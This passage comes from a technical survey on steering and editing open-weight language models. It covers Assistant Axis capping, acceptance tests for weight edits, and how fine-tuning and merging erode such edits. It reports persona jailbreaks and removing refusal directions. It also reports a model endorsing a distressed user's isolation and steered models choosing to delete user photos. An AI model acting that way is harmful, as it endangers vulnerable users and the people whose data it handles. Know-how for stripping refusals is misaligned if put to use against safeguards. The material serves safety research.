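A constant offset s d cannot be stored in a weight matrix, because any matrix multiplied by an input z of zeros gives zeros, and the offset must still be added in that case. The developer has to store it in a bias, as b′ = b + s d. Llama models have no biases where they write to the residual stream, so the developer would have to add one.

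Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, give the general rule. An intervention fits into a linear layer exactly when it has the form h′ = Mh + c, with a fixed matrix M and a fixed vector c. If the layer has matrix W and bias b, the new values are

W′ = MW and b′ = Mb + c.

For a full projection, M is I − ddᵀ and c is zero, where I is the identity matrix. For an offset, M is I and c is s d.

This form also allows corrections whose direction varies with the activation. Zhu and Khalili train a classifier with squared terms to score how strongly an activation shows a concept, then move the activation in the direction that changes the score fastest. The move has the form Mh + c, so they can store it in the weights. In tests on truthfulness, refusal and sycophancy, the method matched or improved on a constant steering vector. It reduces to difference in means when the activations with and without the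 concept are spread out equally in every direction. Zhu and Khalili also prove that any smooth score more complicated than a quadratic gives a move that the software has to recompute at every token.

Software has to check each activation while the model runs to apply a cap, because a cap cannot be written as Mh + c, where h is the activation and M and c are a fixed matrix and vector. With an upper cap of 1, a component of 0 along the direction stays at 0 and a component of 2 becomes 1. A fixed matrix and vector that did this would also turn a component of 1 into 0.5, because they send the midpoint of two inputs to the midpoint of their outputs, but the cap leaves it at 1.

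Capping 16 layers of Llama 3.3 70B adds little computation, roughly 260,000 multiplications per token compared with about 70 billion for the model itself. Researchers usually intervene through hooks, small functions that run whenever a chosen layer finishes, but programs built to serve many users quickly often don't support hooks.

Ko and Chen (2026), in *vLLM Hook v0*, explain that the standard version of vLLM, a major open-source program for serving models, prevents activation steering. Their plug-in makes it possible. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) reports that ordinary hooks do not run in vLLM unless the operator switches off an optimisation that compiles the model's operations in advance. Another plug-in, *vLLM-Lens*, accepts a steering vector as an optional setting in each request. In all these cases, the host must take an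 extra step for the correction to work.

### Capping along the Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used capping to keep three open-weight models close to the helpful character that developers train them to adopt. The models were Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

To find the direction, they drew up a list of 275 roles, from editor and jester to oracle and ghost. For each role they wrote five instructions to play it and combined these with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers per role. A judge model sorted the answers by how fully the model had adopted the role. The researchers averaged the activations over the answers' tokens to get one vector for each role that the model had played convincingly enough. They also collected answers to the same questions from the model in its default character. The axis at each layer is a difference in means:

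Assistant Axis = average activation of the default assistant − average of the fully played role vectors.

A high component along the axis means the model is close to its default character. The axis is also close to the direction along which the role vectors differ most. Roles such as consultant and reviewer lie near the assistant's end, while ghost, bard and hermit lie near the other.

Models moved along this axis in ordinary conversations as well as under attack. The researchers had other language models play the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models being tested mostly stayed near the assistant's end while helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or discussed the nature of AI. In a separate test on Qwen, an answer with a low component along the axis was more likely to be followed by a harmful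 answer to the next question, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The character also mattered, since "angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the assistant but the demon gave more harmful answers.

Because the risk lies at the low end, the researchers set a minimum component rather than a maximum:

h′ = h − min(d·h − τ, 0) d.

If the component is above τ, the activation does not change. In the earlier example with τ = 3, the component of 2.2 is 0.8 too low, so the operation adds 0.8 d and gives (2, 1.48, 2.64). Lu and colleagues call this activation capping, even though it sets a minimum.

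The weight edits above would suit this axis poorly. Full projection would remove the default character along with any departure from it. Amplification multiplies the existing component, so it would help least when that component has become small. In the study, adding a constant offset towards the assistant reduced harmful answers, but Anthropic's *Assistant Axis*, a summary for general readers, warns that constant steering also risks weakening the model's abilities.

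To choose the minimum, the researchers measured components in 912,000 samples of default and role-playing answers. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability. They report that the 25th percentile is also roughly the average for default answers. A minimum so close to the average will also raise some ordinary activations that fall slightly below it.

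Capping had to cover several layers at once to have a useful effect. The best setting was layers 46 to 53 of 64 for Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 for Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers applied the cap at every token.

They tested both models on 1,100 persona jailbreaks, prompts that assign the model a character likely to comply with a harmful request. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%, or roughly 50% according to Anthropic's summary. Scores did not drop noticeably on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and a few rose slightly.

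Without capping, these jailbreaks produce harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time across the three models. After a 60% reduction from such rates, roughly a quarter to a third of the jailbreaks would still work. The researchers used results from these tests to choose the layers and the minimum, so the reduction might be smaller on new jailbreaks.

The benefit can also depend on the software. When Lu and colleagues capped a closely related direction in extra runs, scores were consistently 2–3% lower in vLLM than in Transformers, a library common in research. A host would need to repeat the benchmarks on its own system.

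One of the study's conversations was between Llama 3.3 70B and a simulated user in emotional distress. The user grew attached to the model, which at first described its purpose as providing assistance but later claimed a special relationship. The model's component along the axis fell slowly during the conversation. When the user wanted to stop talking to anyone else and spoke of leaving the world behind, the model endorsed the idea. The researchers then replayed the same user messages with capping on. The model remained supportive but suggested contact with other people, and it recognised the suicidal messages as signs of serious distress. Lu and colleagues do not claim that the capped answers were the best possible. The replay also cannot show how a real user would have reacted to the new answers.

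A later experiment suggests that capping can work without acting on every token. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) replayed another of the study's conversations with Qwen 3 32B and capped activations only while the model wrote its answers, not while it processed the user's messages. The model still stayed near the assistant's end during those answers. A weight edit cannot affect only the answers, because the same matrices process the user's messages too.

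The three models in the original study are smaller than leading models, and none used step-by-step reasoning. Lu and colleagues say that using capping in deployed models remains an open problem. They suggest exploring preventative steering as one alternative. In this method, a developer adds an unwanted trait's direction to the activations during training, so that the training data no longer pushes the weights towards that trait.

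### Caps in other languages

A cap needs a threshold as well as a direction, and Lu and colleagues calibrated their threshold in English. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) repeated the extraction for Qwen3-32B in 31 languages, using translations of 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions.

The axes for the 30 other languages ranged in similarity to the English axis from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with an average of 0.743. Random variation between runs does not explain most of these differences, because two separate English extractions had a similarity of 0.969 and two Swahili ones 0.886. Similarity was generally higher for languages with more text on the web. Chinese was an exception, with a similarity of 0.621 despite being among the best-represented languages in the set.

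The researchers then measured the model's default state in each language along the English axis, at the eight layers that Lu and colleagues had capped. Only the English default was above the English threshold, and the defaults furthest below it tended to be in languages with little text on the web. In the 30 languages other than English, an English cap would therefore raise activations even when the model had not drifted from its usual character, so it would lose much of its selectivity and act more like constant steering.

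This finding is only about where the activations lie, because Yoo and colleagues did not generate capped answers in the other languages. The cap might still make those answers safer, and nobody has shown how much it would harm their quality. Native speakers did not check the translations, and the comparison with the threshold covers only one model.

The English direction transferred to other languages better than the English threshold did. Yoo and colleagues steered the model in nine languages while it answered harmful requests that came with a persona jailbreak. Without steering, it gave clear and useful help with 51.1% of them. Strong steering towards the assistant reduced this to 22.9%. Using each language's own direction instead of the English one clearly helped only at the weakest setting, where harmful help was 1.8 percentage points lower. At stronger settings the difference was not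 statistically significant. Steering away from the assistant increased harmful help, on average, by 2.1 points more with the language's own direction than with the English one.

A developer who offers a cap for a multilingual model should therefore calibrate a separate threshold for each language, though some languages may be able to share one direction. The host's software then has to recognise the language of a conversation and handle conversations that mix several.

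### The choice for an open-weight developer

A weight edit is stored in the model file, and Zhu and Khalili note that such files work with existing programs for serving and compressing models. Later training may weaken the effect. The edit is active on every request and in every language, so a side effect limited to one kind of conversation affects everyone who has that kind of conversation.

A run-time intervention can be more selective than a change to the weights. The host can limit it to activations beyond a threshold, to the model's own answers, or to certain services. If a threshold proves wrong for Swahili, the developer can recalculate it and publish the new values without changing the weights. But the intervention works only while the host keeps it on. A closed provider can ensure this on its own servers, while an open-weight developer can only publish the direction, layers and thresholds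 with the model and encourage hosts to use them. Neuronpedia's public demonstration, *Assistant Axis* (2026), lets visitors chat with a capped Llama 3.3 70B beside the default, uncapped version, which is the one people can download.

The choice between a weight edit and a cap can depend on the behaviour. If no user needs a trait, as with a malicious persona, and removing it does little other damage, a weight edit protects the most people. But the model needs a normal component along the Assistant Axis, and only a cap can limit departures from the normal range while leaving values within it unchanged. A developer can also combine the two methods by partly reducing an unwanted trait in the weights and offering hosts a cap for what remains. The cap's threshold must then be calculated from the edited model, because the edit changes the components that the cap checks.

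## Testing whether the edit removes the behaviour and spares the rest

Before releasing an edited model, a developer can run an acceptance test that compares it with the original, using pass marks set in advance for each check. A sensible order is to test the target behaviour on new prompts first, then compare the edit with edits that use random directions, and then test general ability, refusal of harmful requests, other languages and long conversations. The target behaviour comes first because the later checks are unnecessary if the edit does not remove it.

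### The target behaviour on new prompts

This check must use prompts that the developer did not use to find the direction or choose its strength. An edit fails if the behaviour still appears more often than the pass mark allows. It also fails if the behaviour has disappeared only because the answers no longer make sense, so the grader has to count incoherent answers separately.

Suppose the edited model gives 240 answers and none is misaligned. The true rate could still be above zero. If it is p, and the answers are independent of one another, the chance of seeing no misaligned answer is (1 − p)²⁴⁰. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

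p = 1 − 0.05^(1/240) ≈ 3/240 = 1.25%.

At that rate, a million similar conversations with one answer each would contain 12,500 misaligned answers. Dividing 3 by the number of answers works as a shortcut for any large sample without a failure. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 clean answers, and below 0.01% about 30,000.

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7 divided by the number of answers, or 2% for 240 answers. Several of the best results that Vetter and colleagues got by lowering a feature were failure rates of 0.4%, which is one answer in 240.

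Their 240 answers also came from only eight questions, each asked 30 times. Answers to the same question tend to resemble one another, so 30 of them contain less information than answers to 30 different questions. Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size:

effective size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of answers, m is the number per question, and ρ measures how similar answers to the same question are, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (always the same result). If ρ is only 0.1, the 240 answers are worth about 62 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1.25% to about 4.9%. If ρ is 1, they are worth eight, and up to 31% of all questions could still trigger the behaviour. Asking 240 different questions once each takes the same computing time and gives a much stronger result.

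Trying many edits on the same questions weakens the evidence further. If a model still shows the behaviour in 2% of its answers after an edit, it has a 0.8% chance of giving 240 clean answers. If a developer tries 40 such edits, the chance that at least one looks perfect is about 27%. The developer should therefore choose the edit on one set of questions and test it on another.

The number of answers needed also depends on how often the original model shows the behaviour. A fall from 35% to 5% is obvious in 240 answers, but the developer needs about 2,300 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1% at the usual 5% significance level. If the original model never shows the behaviour on the test prompts, the test cannot detect an improvement.

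### A removal that changed almost nothing

*The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) shows how little a successful edit can change. The researchers looked for a direction that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, anger, harmless bodily sensations and similar subjects. They found one in all 25 open-weight models they examined, which had 2 to 72 billion parameters.

Adding the pain direction had large effects. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B to engage with questions about its own state, then had it choose between a button that deleted the user's photos and one that did nothing. The model never chose to delete the photos without steering, but did so in 75% of trials with the direction added.

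The researchers then edited the weights of all 25 models to project out the pain direction, and confirmed that the activations' component along it was zero at every layer. They tested the edited models on 100 conversations of the kinds that had activated the direction most, such as insults and repeated rejection of the model's work. The answers of 24 models were essentially unchanged, but Gemma 2 2B began to treat some hostile messages as jokes. It did so in 26 of 100 conversations after the researchers removed two versions of the pain direction together, and in none before the edit or after they removed a random direction.

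Tagliabue and colleagues point out that the models had shown no distress in these conversations before the removal, and had mostly agreed with the user or said that AI has no human feelings. Because there was hardly any behaviour to change, the result does not prove that the direction is unimportant. It might still matter in conversations where a model does express distress.

Measuring the component along the direction shows only whether the developer installed the edit correctly. This is worth checking, because one of the study's run-time versions, which used a different direction at each layer, reduced the component by only about 40%. But even if the component is zero, an acceptance test still needs to check for the behaviour, using prompts that produce it in the original model.

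### Random directions

An edit can reduce a behaviour simply by disturbing the model. To rule this out, the developer repeats the test with random directions. The edit fails if many of them reduce the behaviour about as much as the chosen one.

Random changes used as controls have to be as large as the real edit. In a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, an activation's component along a random direction is typically 1/64 of the activation's length. Projecting out a random direction therefore changes the activation very little, and almost any meaningful direction would look special by comparison. A fairer control moves the activation along a random direction by the same distance as the real edit does.

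A result at the 5% level requires at least 19 random directions, because a chosen direction that is no better than a random one has a 1 in 20 chance of beating all 19. Vetter and colleagues exceeded this minimum by testing 50 random features in each of three models.

The pain study shows the value of testing more random directions. In an early version of the button experiment, each harmful button also came with a promise to relieve the model's pain. Qwen 2.5 32B chose the harmful button more often with the pain direction than with a pool of ten random directions, for all five kinds of harm. But when the researchers tested 100 random directions separately, 22 produced at least as many harmful choices overall as the pain direction. In four other comparisons, which did not mention relief, at most five of the 100 did. The effect was therefore much more specific to the pain direction in some tests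 than in others.

Tagliabue and colleagues also asked the steered model which button would be better to press and, separately, which would be worse. On 52% of prompts, it named the harmful button both times. Its answers on those prompts did not depend on the question, so they do not show that the model had come to prefer harm, as a developer who had seen only the first experiment might have concluded. The results also held only within a narrow range of steering strengths. At half the strength, most choices stayed close to normal, and at one and a half times the strength, they depended on which button came first. Every check in an acceptance test should therefore use the exact strength the developer plans to release.

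### General ability

The edited model should answer ordinary questions as well as the original. A damaging edit can lower its scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics or make its text less fluent. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) applied five steering methods to four open-weight models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to reduce false refusals. In an extreme case, a method that trains a steering vector directly on good answers cut Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test from 62% to 33% and made its text far less fluent.

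The other methods caused no statistically significant loss on MMLU or on a mathematics test, but each test used only 500 questions, too few to rule out a loss of several points. At an accuracy near 50%, a score based on 500 questions has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so two such scores can differ by six points by chance if the samples are independent. Steering by difference in means lowered Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU accuracy from 55% to 48%, and even this drop was not statistically significant.

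A developer should decide on the largest acceptable drop in score, such as two points, and pass the edit only if the test can rule out a larger one. This takes several thousand questions, or fewer if the original and edited models answer the same questions and the developer compares their answers one by one, because differences in difficulty between questions then cancel out.

The check also has to cover every model size the developer releases. In the pain study, Qwen 2.5 32B still scored 99.6% on 130 simple two-choice questions when steered. The 72B version, steered at a strength chosen for that model, fell from 100% to 76.5%.

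### Refusal of harmful requests

An edit fails the refusal check if the model helps with more harmful requests than before. This can happen even when the edit is unrelated to safety and leaves the model's general ability intact.

In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested steering on 100 harmful requests that the models refused without steering. When steered in random directions, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time on average, and Qwen2.5-7B 3.8%. Steering Llama with each of 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder also gave an average of 4.6%. Of these features, 817 led to a harmful answer to at least one request, and the features with the strongest effect represented harmless concepts. At the strength used, Llama's MMLU accuracy fell by less than 1%, so a test of general ability would not have revealed the problem.

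These interventions were large: in Llama, each one added a vector three-quarters as long as a typical activation, whereas a projection removes only the component already present along one direction. The results therefore apply most directly to adding large vectors, and a weight edit may do less damage. But the harmless features had almost no similarity to the model's refusal direction, so a developer needs to test refusals directly, even if the edit is perpendicular to that direction.

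Testing whether an edit causes harmful answers takes more than a handful of harmful requests. If it causes them 4.6% of the time, a test with 20 independent requests has a 39% chance of finding none, compared with less than 1% for a test with 100. The requests should also cover many subjects. With random steering, Llama gave harmful answers to 13% of requests about fraud and deception but only 0.1% of those for sexual content. No single feature affected more than 35 of the 100 requests tested, and a feature that weakened refusal on one subject often had little effect on others.

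### Reducing false refusals

The risk of weakening a model's refusal of dangerous requests is greatest when the edit is meant to make the model refuse less. For example, a request for a realistic prop knife for a play resembles a request about a weapon, and the developer wants the model to help with the prop while still refusing dangerous requests about weapons.

Xinpeng Wang and colleagues proposed a method for this in 2025, in work separate from the OpenAI study of persona features. It uses one direction for false refusals, f, and another for justified refusals, r, which has length one. Before the projection, the method removes the part of f that lies along r:

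f′ = f − (f·r) r.

For example, if f = (0.6, 0.8) and r = (1, 0), then f′ = (0, 0.8), which scales to (0, 1). Projecting this direction out of an activation changes only the second number. The first number, the component along r, stays the same, so the model should keep its justified refusals.

Goyal and Daumé included this method, partial orthogonalisation, in their comparison. They tested whether the models answered harmless requests that sound harmful, and whether they stayed safe on plainly harmful requests, both with and without a jailbreak placed before the request. The jailbreak test combined 25 jailbreaks with 100 harmful requests. The table shows the scores before and after the edit, on a scale from 0 to 1.

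| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety on harmful requests with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.43 → 1.00 | 0.97 → 0.94 | 0.55 → 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.52 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.93 | 0.60 → 0.48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.64 → 0.92 | 0.95 → 0.96 | 0.92 → 0.83 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.35 → 0.55 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.50 |

After the edit, the models answered many more harmless requests, and their safety on plain harmful requests stayed about the same or rose. But resistance to jailbreaks fell in all four models. It also fell with every other method in the comparison, by 5 to 30 percentage points, even though the researchers had included examples of justified refusals when they computed the directions.

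The geometry of the activations may explain this. When Goyal and Daumé plotted activations from Qwen2.5-7B, harmful requests with a jailbreak lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful requests did. A jailbreak disguises a harmful request, so an edit that makes the model more willing to answer requests in the harmless region would also affect the disguised ones. The plot covers only one layer of one model, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

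The first column is also flawed because it counts every answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, even a useless one. Nor does a refusal phrase reliably indicate a safe answer. Korznikov and colleagues saw steered answers that opened with a disclaimer and then gave the harmful content, so the grader needs to read the whole answer.

Goyal and Daumé warn that adding jailbreaks to the examples used to tune the edit may not protect the model against new ones. The developer should therefore reserve some types of jailbreak for the acceptance test and not use them until the edit is final.

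### Several kinds of refusal

Removing the direction for false refusals can also remove justified ones, and the share lost varies widely between models. Joad and colleagues, whose directions for 11 kinds of refusal were described earlier, removed each direction in turn and counted how many justified refusals disappeared. Removing the direction for false refusals eliminated 73.5% of justified refusals in Qwen-7B-Chat, 32.9% in Llama-3-8B and 4.0% in Gemma 2 9B.

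The choice of test prompts matters just as much. In this test, removing the safety direction eliminated at most 14.1% of justified refusals in any of the three models, but in another test in the same paper, refusals of harmful prompts collapsed. A developer who ran only the first test would have judged the edit much safer than it was, so the check needs several independent sets of harmful requests.

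Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to look for the features behind each kind of refusal. A small group of features was active across many kinds, and a larger number belonged to only one or a few. The shared group would explain why reducing one kind of refusal alone is difficult. The specialised features seem to affect the wording. The reason given for refusing, such as safety or an unclear or impossible request, depended on which direction was added.

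A single refusal rate doesn't show which kinds of request the model refuses, so the developer should report separate rates for dangerous requests, incomplete questions, tasks beyond the model's abilities and harmless requests. If a model used to say that it could not see an attached image and now invents a description of it, the edit has failed even if the model still refuses every dangerous request.

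### Other languages and long conversations

A direction found in English may work differently in other languages, just as a threshold set in English for capping the Assistant Axis did not suit the other 30 languages tested. The edit fails this check if, in any language, the unwanted behaviour survives or the edit damages the model's abilities or refusals.

An average over languages can hide such a failure. If a behaviour appears in 10% of answers in only one of 31 languages, the average is only 0.3%. Spreading 240 answers over 31 languages gives about eight answers each, and there is a 43% chance that a behaviour with a 10% rate won't appear in any of the eight. To show that the rate is below 1% in every language, the developer needs about 300 answers without the behaviour in each, or 9,300 in total. A smaller test can concentrate on the languages that most users will write in, but the developer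 should say which languages it left out.

Long conversations need a separate check because models can drift from their default character over many turns, as Lu and colleagues found. An edit fails if the behaviour returns late in a conversation, or if answers that were fine at the start become repetitive or incoherent. The refusal studies above used single requests, so they cannot show whether an edited model becomes easier to persuade as a conversation goes on.

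In multi-turn tests, the developer should count conversations instead of answers. Sixteen conversations of 15 turns produce 240 answers, but if none contains a failure, up to 17% of similar conversations could still contain one. Even if each answer has only an independent 1.25% chance of being misaligned, about 17% of 15-turn conversations will include at least one misaligned answer.

Automated users can produce the hundreds of conversations that this check requires. The developer should still read some of them in full, because a grader given one answer at a time may miss a gradual change over the conversation.

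### Whether a simpler remedy works as well

An edit can pass all these checks and still not be the best remedy. The developer could instead add an instruction to the system prompt or fine-tune the model on good examples.

Fine-tuning is a strong alternative to editing out a direction when the unwanted behaviour is emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues, who found the persona features in GPT-4o, realigned a misaligned model by training it on about 200 benign examples. That takes far less work than training a sparse autoencoder and testing 1,000 features, and, like a weight edit, it reaches everyone who downloads the model. However, the misalignment came from a short fine-tuning run, and behaviour learned during a model's main training may take more examples to change. Fine-tuning also changes many weights in ways that are hard to describe, so the retrained model needs the same acceptance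 test as an edited one.

Simpler methods also did better on AxBench, a broader benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in 2025. It measures how well different methods make a model bring a given concept into its answers. Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning, and features from sparse autoencoders did worse than simpler ways of finding a direction.

AxBench gives only indirect evidence about removing a behaviour, because its main task is adding a concept, even one that doesn't fit the question. It measures whether the answers are coherent but, as Goyal and Daumé note, not whether related behaviours stay the same. They reviewed 12 benchmarks and steering methods, including RePS and HyperSteer, which came after AxBench, and found that none had tested whether safeguards still held under attack. A highly ranked method could therefore still make a model easier to jailbreak.

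The fairest comparison applies the same six checks to an instruction, a small fine-tuning run and the weight edit, all on the same model. An instruction is the easiest to try, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot make hosts keep it. If fine-tuning on 200 good examples removes the behaviour with no more side effects than the edit, the developer has little reason to search for a direction. The search is easier to justify when good examples are hard to write, when fine-tuning damages other abilities, or when the developer needs a correction whose strength hosts can adjust.

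## What ordinary fine-tuning does to the edit after release

An acceptance test covers only the version the developer releases. Downstream users may then fine-tune, merge or compress the model, and each step may change how well the edit works.

### Two edits, then ordinary training

To measure what further training does to an edit, Glass and colleagues edited five open-weight chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and then trained them on general-purpose data. One edit suppressed refusal by projecting out the refusal direction, completely in three Llama models and partially in Qwen3-14B and SOLAR-10.7B. The other was the brevity edit described earlier, which shortens answers by strengthening a direction.

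Few developers want a model that never refuses, but refusal is a useful stand-in for any learned behaviour that a developer has suppressed, because it is easy to measure. Most chat models refuse nearly all plainly harmful requests, and a grader can recognise a refusal fairly reliably. If refusal returns after ordinary fine-tuning, a suppressed persona might return too.

The researchers trained each edited model in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate 262,144 example answers from OpenOrca, a public collection of instructions and responses. In reinforcement learning, a second model scored the edited model's answers to requests from a public Anthropic dataset. Both methods could change every weight in the model.

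Both kinds of training worked somewhat against the refusal edit, though neither was meant to undo the edits. Glass and colleagues estimate that about 0.1% of the OpenOrca answers, roughly 260, are refusals. In the reinforcement learning, the scoring model gave harmful answers low marks. Little in either dataset worked against the brevity edit.

### The preservation score

To measure how much of an edit's effect remains after training, Glass and colleagues use a preservation score:

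preservation = (original rate − rate after training) / (original rate − rate after the edit).

A score of 1 means the whole effect remains, and 0 means the behaviour is back at its original level. The score exceeds 1 if training strengthens the effect, and is negative if the behaviour ends up beyond its original level.

Llama-3.1-8B refused 96% of 100 harmful requests before the edit, 1% after it, and 51% after supervised fine-tuning. Its preservation score is therefore

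(0.96 − 0.51) / (0.96 − 0.01) = 0.45 / 0.95 = 0.47,

so the model lost slightly more than half of the edit's effect. The table shows the refusal rates for all five models.

| Model | Original | After the edit | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Preservation, supervised | Preservation, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% | 0.38 | 1.00 |
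| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% | 0.56 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% | 0.15 | 0.98 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% | −0.04 | 0.89 |

On average, the models lost 69% of the suppression under supervised fine-tuning and 2% under reinforcement learning. The loss varied widely between models, with Llama-3-8B keeping more than half of the suppression and SOLAR-10.7B keeping none by this measure.

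As a control, Glass and colleagues gave the same supervised fine-tuning to the unedited models. The refusal rate of unedited SOLAR rose from 60% to 79%, while the edited version ended at 62%, so the edit still made a difference of 17 percentage points. The rise in unedited SOLAR also shows that this training can increase refusal in a model that was never edited. The other four models already refused almost everything before the training, so they could not show a similar rise. Some of the refusal that appeared in the edited models may therefore be newly learned, not recovered.

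The brevity edit lasted better under supervised fine-tuning, with an average preservation score of 0.73, but no model scored close to that average. The three Llama models kept the whole effect or gave even shorter answers. SOLAR's answers returned to their original length, and Qwen3-14B scored 0.29. Qwen's score makes a small change look large, because its answers were short from the start and grew by only about ten tokens. After reinforcement learning, brevity scored 1.03 on average. Unedited models also gave shorter answers after reinforcement learning, averaging 95.9 tokens, but edited models averaged 59.4, so the edit accounts for most of the difference.

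These figures do not show that reinforcement learning preserves edits better, because the two methods used different data, and the supervised run had more than twice as many training steps and ten times the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Glass and colleagues also warn against comparing the methods. They think preservation depends on how strongly the training data counteracts the edit, which would explain why refusal returned more than long answers did. But they did not vary the share of counteracting examples, so nobody knows whether 0.01% would have been enough or whether 1% would have restored refusal completely.

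The result applies most directly to edits against false refusals, because public instruction datasets often contain refusals. Customer-service records and legal documents contain fewer examples that could bring back a malicious persona, so an edit against one may last longer, but the study did not test such an edit.

### The behaviour returned but the edit remained

One would expect training to restore the behaviour by restoring the old weights. Glass and colleagues checked this by comparing two changes: E, the change the edit made to the weights, and U, the change that training made afterwards. The share of the edit that training reversed is

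reversal = −(E·U) / (E·E),

where E and U are long lists of numbers and the dot has the same meaning as in d·h. If training exactly cancels the edit, U equals −E and the reversal is 1. Suppose instead that the edit changed two weights by (−2, 0) and training then changed them by (0.1, 3). The reversal is 0.2 / 4 = 0.05, or 5%, even though training moved the weights further than the edit did, because it moved them mostly in another direction.

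Across all 20 training runs, fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of the edit, and 0.09% on average. The maximum came from supervised fine-tuning of SOLAR, the run in which refusal returned completely. The strength of the edited matrices along the direction recovered by less than 2% in every run and did not correlate significantly with the return of the behaviour.

Training changed the weights along the direction 2.9 times as much as along a random one. But in the six runs that began with a full projection, where the comparison is possible, the new pattern of weights along the direction had a similarity of only 0.071 to the old one. The trained matrices again wrote a little along the direction, but in response to different inputs.

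Developers therefore cannot tell from inspecting the weights whether a correction still works. A fine-tuned copy can retain more than 99% of the edit and still refuse 86% of harmful requests, as Qwen3-14B did.

It is unknown how the behaviour returned. Glass and colleagues suggest that the models route around the edit, but did not trace how. They measured only the attention and feed-forward matrices that write to the residual stream, although training also changed other matrices. One plausible explanation is that the edited models could still recognise harmful requests through the separate harmfulness signal described earlier, and needed to learn only a new link from recognition to refusal.

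Nobody has tested whether the old direction controls the returned behaviour. If it does not, reapplying the same edit would achieve little, and the developer would have to find a new direction. Glass and colleagues expect this outcome, but they did not reapply the edit after training.

### Edited facts and unlearned knowledge

Research on another kind of weight edit also suggests that fine-tuning can undo a correction without changing the edited weights. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) studied knowledge editing, which changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a factual question. They fine-tuned the edited models on unrelated tasks and found that training only the unedited layers erased more of the edited facts than training all the layers did.

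The losses varied as widely as in the refusal experiment. In one set of comparisons, full fine-tuning reduced the success rate of factual edits by an average of 38%, but by 4.5% for GPT-J and 74% for Llama 2, so here too a result from one model does not reliably predict the result from another. These percentages do not show how a persona edit would fare, because a factual edit changes one association, while a directional edit affects everything the model writes along a direction.

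Fine-tuning can undo unlearning, which trains a model to lose specific knowledge, even when the new data is unrelated to that knowledge. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) took models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge and fine-tuned them on school mathematics and on sorting news articles. Two unlearning methods lost their effect. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, found that more knowledge returned when the new training data overlapped more with the data used for unlearning. A fine-tuner can reduce the risk of undoing an edit by removing examples of the unwanted behaviour from the training data, but cannot rule it out.

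### Adapters and merged models

Many fine-tuners leave the original weights unchanged and instead train an adapter, a small set of extra matrices whose output the model adds to that of the original ones. The most common kind is LoRA. A check of the edited matrices would still find the edit intact, but the adapter can also write to the residual stream, including along the direction that the edit removed.

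Glass and colleagues expect their finding about the weights to hold for LoRA, but they tested only full fine-tuning, which they regard as the worst case for an edit. Evidence from edited facts is mixed on whether adapters do less damage than full fine-tuning, so an adapter's small size does not guarantee that an edit will survive. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, two kinds of adapter reduced the success of edits by 29% to 30% on average, less than full fine-tuning did. In GPT-J, however, adapters caused losses of 19% to 24%, several times the loss from full fine-tuning.

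Merging combines the weights of two or more related models, often by averaging them. *Model Merging* (2026) describes a common use: people merge a fine-tuned model with its base model to recover general skills that fine-tuning weakened. If the base model does not have the developer's edit, this also weakens the edit. Let W be an unedited matrix and W − ddᵀW the same matrix with a direction d projected out. A merge that gives the unedited matrix a share s produces

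(1 − s)(W − ddᵀW) + sW = W − (1 − s) ddᵀW.

An equal merge (s = 0.5) halves the strength of a full projection. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) shows this kind of recovery in practice. A model trained to prove theorems had almost stopped using external tools. Merging it with its base model restored tool use, and a larger share of the base model restored more of it but weakened the proofs.

However, behaviour need not change in proportion to the weights. In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) merged two published adapters in various proportions. Both adapters cause emergent misalignment; one was trained on bad medical advice and the other on risky financial advice. The merged models kept 83% to 96% of the broad misalignment expected from averaging the two parents. When Zhou and Rodolà instead merged the medical adapter equally with a harmless one, only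 about 1% remained.

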